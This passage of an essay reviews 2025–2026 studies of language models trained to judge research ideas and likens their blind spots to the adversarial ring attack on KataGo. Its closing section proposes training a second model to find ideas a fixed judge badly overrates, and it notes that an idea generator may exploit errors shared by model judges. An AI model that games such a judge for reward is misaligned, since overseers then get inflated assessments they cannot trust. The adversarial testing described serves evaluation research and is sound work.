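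Reasoning can also repeat an error, because many steps in an argument about a research idea are judgments about what is likely or important, and the same model makes them. *Reinforcement learning, agency, and taste* notes that a language model has no separate value function and has to build its own evaluation as it reasons. The essay also argues that AlphaZero's fixed search keeps it mostly within positions that its networks can judge. A person or language model can reason with new concepts, whose value often becomes clear only in hindsight. Using new concepts lets them explore much further, but also makes them more likely to reach ideas they judge poorly.

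Broad knowledge is therefore a good reason not to expect research judges to fail in the same way as KataGo, but it doesn't show that their judgment is sound where no precedent helps. Sutskever was sceptical of this in Patel's interview, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was describing the models of late 2025 and gave no measurement to support the observation.

### Experiments as a check

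KataGo's search can't reliably correct a misjudged ring because the same value network scores most of the positions the search reaches. Experiments don't have this problem because their results come from the world. A lab can also abandon a failed project and start another, while a Go player who has lost a ring has usually lost the game. Experiments are therefore a better safeguard than anything KataGo can do during a game, at least for ideas that someone tries.

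How well experiments correct a research judgment depends on how certain the judge was beforehand, because a failed experiment doesn't always mean that the idea is bad. Sutskever described this problem when explaining why researchers need a top-down belief. If the idea is right but the code has a bug, a researcher who always trusts the data will give up too early. Deciding whether to keep debugging also requires taste.

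Suppose an experiment on a good idea fails 20% of the time, because of bugs and bad luck, and an experiment on a bad idea fails 80% of the time. A judge that initially gives the idea a 70% chance of being good should lower that to 37% after one failure. A judge that starts at 99% should still be at 96% after one failure and 61% after three, and should fall below 50% only after the fourth. If each experiment takes three months, the second judge's overconfidence will keep the lab on the idea for nine extra months. The calculation assumes the failures are independent, but a single undetected bug could cause all four.

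Some ideas also need years of work or expensive equipment before they produce any result. The initial judgment matters most for these ideas because it decides whether the work happens.

### People misjudge novel ideas too

Human experts also reject good ideas, so it would be unfair to require a learned judge to be perfect. *Research Taste Exercises* includes a comment from the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas others called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, because researchers whose mentors were right to discourage them have fewer successes to talk about.

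People have also never faced the kind of test that KataGo failed. In the thread with Wu's comments, one participant imagined querying a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to train an opponent. Nobody can do this, so we don't know whether top players have weaknesses that such an opponent would find. Sutskever thinks people's built-in value function is "very, very robust", with a few exceptions such as addiction. But his main example was a teenager learning to drive, who finds out within seconds when something goes wrong, and good judgment about driving doesn't imply good judgment about research.

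A learned judge could therefore be better than any individual expert and worth using. But replacing many human judges with copies of one model can also make a good but strange idea less likely to find support. Suppose such an idea goes to ten funders, each with a 10% chance of supporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is about 65%. If they all use the same model and get the same answer from it, the chance is only 10%.

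Human judges aren't independent either. Olah writes that collaborators and advisers strongly influence a researcher's taste, and he suggests looking for neighbouring schools of research that disagree. So the figure for ten human funders is probably between 10% and 65%. Using models from ten different companies might not get much closer to 65%, because Sutskever told Patel that pre-trained models are "pretty much the same" when they learn from the same data. He thought that later training was beginning to make them differ, and that agents competing on one problem might have a reason to choose different approaches.

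## What do tests of learned research taste show about novel directions?

Since mid-2025, several research groups have trained language models to judge research ideas and tested them on ideas the models hadn't seen. These tests are directly relevant to the argument from Go, but an idea can be unseen in different ways. It may come from a later year, from another field, or from a line of work with few precedents in the training data, and only the last is a novel direction. For example, a 2025 paper that refines a popular method from 2024 is new to the model but similar to work it was trained on.

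### Three trained judges

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge model to predict which of two papers had more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. Each pair matched two papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. The judge reads both titles and abstracts and writes out its reasoning before choosing. In training, it received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

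Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results instead. Each of their examples has a research goal, two methods, and a label for the method that won on more benchmarks (standard tests). For instance, the judge might have to predict which of two jailbreaking methods succeeds more often. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods from conference papers and added a tool that finds and summarises earlier work. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024.

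In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models on 10,619 pairs of ideas about language processing. They took their labels from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. The test ideas didn't appear in training but came from the same years as the training ideas.

All three groups showed the judge each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A judge that guesses independently each time would score 25%, while one that guesses once per pair and keeps the same choice when the order is swapped would score 50%.

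| Judge | Label | Cases like the training data | Later papers | Other fields | Unpublished ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Citations | 82.7% | 83.1% | 70.9–83.3% | – |
| Wen and colleagues | Benchmark results | – | 77.0% | – | 63.6% |
| Mule and colleagues | Leaderboard scores | 77.1% | – | 45.7% | – |

Training helped in every case. Before it, Tong and colleagues' model scored 69.7% on cases like its training data, Wen and colleagues' GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, and Mule and colleagues' model scored 20%. General-purpose models varied in how close they came to the trained ones. GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the leaderboard pairs, well behind the trained judge, but GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% on the citation pairs, about one point behind the trained model.

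Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer consistently, which isn't taste. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained improved from 5.3% to 61.9% with training. Its initial score was far below what guessing would give, so it must have chosen mostly by the order in which the two papers appeared.

### A new year or a new field

The citation judge performed no worse on papers from a later year. This shows that what makes papers popular changes slowly, at least over a year. The result is weaker evidence about how the judge would do on unfamiliar work, since most papers in any year continue earlier work.

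The labels also favour work that people take up quickly. The 2025 papers had little time to collect citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few at first. A judge trained on early citations would learn to rate such papers low, and a test based on early citations would count those ratings as correct. KataGo's self-play labels have the same defect when neither copy of the program finds the capture.

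In one example, the judge correctly predicts that a paper on a training algorithm will get more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasons include the generality of the topic, wider trends in research, and "citation momentum". These are sensible grounds for predicting popularity, but citation momentum can't help assess a direction that nobody has worked on.

The citation judge also picked the paper with the better peer-review score in 88.5% of pairs, and the one with more online attention in 86.3%. It has therefore learned more than how to count citations. But all three measures record how a community reacted to a paper, so their agreement can't show that the judge would recognise a good idea the community dislikes.

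To test how well judges handle new fields, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on computer science alone. Their main model's accuracy on physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% when it was trained on all fields. Training on computer science therefore gave it about two fifths of the gain from training on all fields. Another model of similar size reached 79.1% on physics after the same narrow training, close to the 79.4% it reached with all fields. It isn't clear why the two models differ so much. Physics wasn't wholly new to either model, because both had already been trained on a wide range of text.

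The leaderboard judge did much worse outside its field. Mule and colleagues tested it on 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%. These pairs were harder in general, since GPT-5's accuracy also fell, from 61.1% to 46.0%. But the trained judge lost 31 points while GPT-5 lost 15, so the judge's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared.

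Versions of the judge that reasoned before answering did slightly better on the new fields, up to 49.1%. By the end of training, the best version's explanations had become superficial. They sometimes justified a choice by calling the idea "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a preference for recent ideas would work well on leaderboards, where newer methods are often stronger. The same preference would be a poor guide to untested directions, because it would favour them just for being new.

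### Choosing the method or choosing the goal

*TastyBench*, a LessWrong post, divides research taste into strategic taste, which it describes as picking which mountain to climb, and tactical taste, which it describes as choosing how to climb it. Wen et al. and Mule et al. test tactical taste, because they fix the goal and compare two methods for reaching it.

The labels in these tests couldn't easily cover strategic taste. A leaderboard exists only once people agree on how to measure progress, so it has no entry for a direction that changes what is worth measuring. Published papers also underrepresent failures, because researchers often drop a failed method without writing it up.

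*TastyBench* tried to measure strategic taste by asking leading models which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did quite badly, but *TastyBench* also suggests that citations are probably a flawed measure of taste.

### Ideas that nobody had published

Wen and colleagues also tested their judge on ideas that had never appeared on the internet. An earlier study had collected 35 ideas, about half from human experts and half from an AI system, and had paid researchers to carry them out, which took an average of 103 hours per idea. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs.

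The judge got 21 of the 33 right, or 63.6%. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 78%, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the new idea won. If it usually lost, a judge that always picked the existing method could have matched or beaten this score.

All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, an area with many published precedents. The test is therefore a good check on whether the judge had memorised published results, but a weak measure of its judgment about novel directions.

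The paper reports the judge's accuracy, 63.6%, but not its confidence. The judge could have made its twelve errors at 55% confidence, as one would expect from a well-calibrated judge of hard questions, or at 99% confidence and all on the same kind of idea, which would resemble KataGo's error on rings.

The citation judge's training, unlike KataGo's log loss, does not reward expressions of doubt, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

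In Wen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 did worse when trained to write out its reasoning before answering, although reasoning in words might let a judge catch its own errors. Its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it answered directly. The training used the model's own explanations that had led to correct answers, but Wen and colleagues suspect that these were often unsound. Mule and colleagues got much better results when they used rewards for correct answers to train models to reason, though on familiar cases those models still didn't match the one that answered directly.

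### What models propose when they choose for themselves

A judge can only assess ideas that someone has proposed. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI systems propose ideas, so their test is closer to a test of a policy network than of a value network. They gave the systems the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

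Human papers don't often match one another either, so the researchers used the rate at which they do as the human level. The AI proposals reached 26% of that rate for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the approach. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, and 4% shared an approach. For proposals from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with assigned topics, the figures were 1.8% and 0.1%.

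Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals raised the match rate only slowly, and the rate levelled off well below the human level. The ideas that the models keep missing resemble overlooked moves in Go.

Even with a low match rate, the proposals could be good ideas that people haven't had yet. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers assess 192 documents, half proposals and half human papers, without telling them which were which. The table gives average scores out of 100.

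| Documents | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that match a 2026 paper | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| AI proposals that match none | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| All 2026 papers in the sample | 75.4 | 70.7 | 49.5 |

The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The scores only partly support this. Unmatched proposals scored lower on feasibility and expected success, but their overall ratings were almost the same as those of matched proposals.

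The comparison with human papers is also not quite fair. Reviewers correctly suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of proposals, which may have lowered the scores. The human ideas had survived months of work before publication, while nobody had tried the proposals. A proposal was "unmatched" if no paper from eight months of 2026 shared its idea, so an idea that researchers take up in 2030 would count as a miss.

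Matching human papers isn't a reliable sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout, one of the two older models in the study, matched more human ideas than any other model, yet reviewers rated it lowest. These results show that models' proposals differ from what researchers do next and that experts expect less of those proposals. They don't show that the experts are right.

Zhong and colleagues cite *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, by Si and colleagues, in which experts at first preferred ideas from models to ideas from people. The advantage narrowed once researchers carried out the ideas, so it took experiments to show that the experts had overrated the models' ideas relative to the human ones.

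### Preferences that models share

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested something closer to strategic taste. Its 80 questions drew on 19 machine learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. Each question gave the goal and results of one paper and two possible next steps, one recommended in that paper and the other taken from a similar paper.

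Eight models chose the authors' direction in both orders between 45.0% and 67.5% of the time, and the borrowed direction in both orders between 15.0% and 36.2% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't call choosing the borrowed direction wrong, because that direction may be better, and authors have their own reasons for what they want to do next.

The eight models tended to disagree with the authors on the same questions. Their average rate of disagreement was 26%. If each had disagreed independently at that rate, at least four would have disagreed on about 11 of the 80 questions, and none on about seven. In fact, at least four disagreed on 24 questions and none on 35. Some of this overlap must come from the questions themselves, since any sensible judge would reject a weak recommendation. But it also suggests that several models would often give the same answer, as several Go programs do when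 they judge rings.

Many of the shared departures moved towards larger scale or broader generality. In one, the researchers wanted to build their method into existing software, while GPT-5.2 Pro chose to test whether the method generalised. Rewording the prompt did not change most of these choices. The study used one answer per prompt and left an analysis of the models' confidence to future work.

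People also differ about which direction is best, so a single score can't be right for everyone. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. The paper's system learned from 15 choices per researcher and then predicted ten more.

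The system scored 0.693 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. A version that ignored individual differences scored 0.680, so the personal data added little on average. With 70 test choices, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The test choices were new, but they came from the same people and the same field as the training choices. Fan and colleagues also used the researchers' confidence in scoring, not the system's.

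Experts can reduce such disagreement by talking. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals, discussed their disagreements, and then revised their scores. *TASTE* keeps only the labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. It estimates that experienced researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time.

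Keeping only the confident labels makes the benchmark more reliable, but it may remove the most unusual proposals, because experts are likely to be unsure about them. Fable 5's score therefore measures its performance on cases where experts found the answer fairly clear. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time. By that reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web.

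### Can a model tell that an idea is new?

Discounting scores for unfamiliar ideas requires recognising which ideas are unfamiliar. Several studies suggest that language models are poor at judging this, even when given the relevant earlier work.

The largest test uses 1,381 ideas that experts wrote and other people scored for novelty from 1 to 5. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports that no model correctly identified any of the ideas at the lowest level, "not novel". The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and seemed to look for something new in every idea, even when there was nothing new. On the same ideas, *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that models' scores were wrong by about one level on average. The best model got 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives each of the five levels equal weight. On that measure, a judge that gave every idea the same score would get about 13 if half the ideas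 belonged at that level, and close to 20 at most.

These errors look different from KataGo's because the models' scores cluster near the middle of the scale rather than at the ends. But if a routine variation and a new line of research both get a 4, a reader can't tell from the scores which one to discount.

Novelty is even harder to judge when a model wrote the ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six language models as judges of novelty and found that small changes to the prompt could change their accuracy substantially. In pairwise comparisons, the judges became worse and less stable when the pairs included model-written ideas. Literature search, longer reasoning, and more expensive purpose-built judges were of limited help.

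*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes an error more like a Go program overvaluing a position. The study compared research questions from real papers with questions written by models. Model judges rated the model-written questions as highly novel in every respect, and favoured them even more strongly in side-by-side comparisons. Experts in the field sharply disagreed and preferred the questions from real papers, which they found broader and less obvious.

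Like a confident misjudgment, this error is one-sided and affects a recognisable class of cases. But the evidence that it is an error comes from expert opinion, and nobody pursued the questions to see which led to better research.

Models also seem to be too generous about soundness. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores, so the labels are again human judgments. Zhong and colleagues summarise the finding as models rating unsound ideas as sound.

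### The human record

Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that human reviewers marked down highly novel research proposals. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found that novel papers tend to gain recognition late. A judge that learns from review scores may therefore pick up the reviewers' bias, and one that learns from early citations will be trained on many novel papers before their citation counts reflect their value.

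Such a judge would tend to underrate novel work, whereas the novelty studies found that models overrated ideas that only looked new. A lab could make both errors at once if its judge overrates ideas generated by the lab's own system and passes over a person's odd but good proposal.

Experts also struggle with the narrower task of predicting results. Wen and colleagues gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 language-processing researchers, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, about chance, while the trained judge was right 64.4% of the time. Counting only the best-performing researcher on each topic, chosen with the answers already known, raised human accuracy only to 60.0%. The judge beat the majority by seven pairs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The researchers also spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would before committing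 months of their own work.

In Trehan and Chopra's trial, the ten participants chose the authors' direction in 61% of their answers. This figure isn't comparable with the models' figures, because each person saw a question in only one order.

Given people's record at judging research, it is reasonable to use a learned judge for routine comparisons, where it may already be better than experts. But that record is no reason to put more trust in the judge's score on a novel direction, since much of its training data comes from the same reviewers, readers and authors.

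### A test modelled on the Go attacks

None of these studies would have found the ring weakness in a Go program, because they measure average accuracy on existing cases. A test modelled on the attacks would keep the judge fixed and train a second model to find ideas the judge gets badly wrong.

In Wen and colleagues' setting, the judge would first have to state the probability that a new method beats an established one. The second model would earn a reward when the judge gave its idea a high probability and an experiment then showed that the idea failed. Without the experiment, the second model might just learn to write good ideas.

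The closest equivalent to counting a finished Go board is a small machine learning experiment that a computer can write and run by itself. Trehan and Chopra mention a system by Si and colleagues that already uses feedback from such experiments to improve model-written ideas. An attack could use a similar system with a different reward.

Outside such experiments, the main obstacle is the time it takes to carry out ideas. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, while carrying out even 1,000 ideas at 103 hours each would take about 50 working years. But once someone suspects that a judge gets a particular kind of idea wrong, confirming the error takes far fewer trials. Suppose a judge gives 20 ideas of one kind a 99% chance of success each, and five of them fail. If the estimates were accurate and the results independent, five or more failures would occur in only about one of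 every 700,000 such sets of 20. Carrying out those 20 ideas would take about one working year.

The later steps could follow the Go research closely:

- Write pairs of descriptions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the result, and check whether the judge's estimate changes, as KataGo's did when the ring closed.
- Ask a person to produce new examples by hand, which would show that the error covers a class of ideas and not one odd wording.
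- Try the same ideas on judges from other companies.
- Train the judge on the failures and attack it again, since KataGo's repairs mostly covered the kinds of ring it had trained on.

This would find bad ideas that the judge overrates. To find good ideas that it rejects, a lab would have to carry out some that the judge rated near zero. A random sample of those would mostly confirm the low ratings, so the second model would have to search for the good ones too.

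A cheaper test would be to remove every paper on one past successful approach from the judge's training data, then ask the judge about the earliest proposals for it. This would test the judge on a new kind of idea, not just on ideas from a later year. The base model must not have read about the approach either, so its training data would have to end before the approach appeared.

Two of the studies each ran part of the full test. Tong and colleagues trained a model to write ideas that their judge would prefer. A majority vote of three other language models then favored its ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the apparent improvement didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so we don't know how many were good and how many exploited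 errors that all the language models share.

Wen and colleagues had real results to check their judge against and looked for its weaknesses, but only among existing pairs of ideas. They had a language model suggest 500 ways the ideas their judge preferred might differ from the others, and kept the 289 that split the test set usefully. For 34 of these, the judge's accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the winning idea lacked the preferred feature. One such feature was a focus on new conceptual frameworks. The judge was right 81.6% of the time when the winning idea had more of this focus, and 61.2% when it had less.

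That is a bias towards ideas that sound conceptually new, but not a blind spot like KataGo's, because the judge was still right more often than not. Splitting up existing pairs could easily miss a worse flaw, since nobody built those pairs to fool the judge. A fuller test would train Tong and colleagues' idea generator against Wen and colleagues' judge, and then run the experiments.
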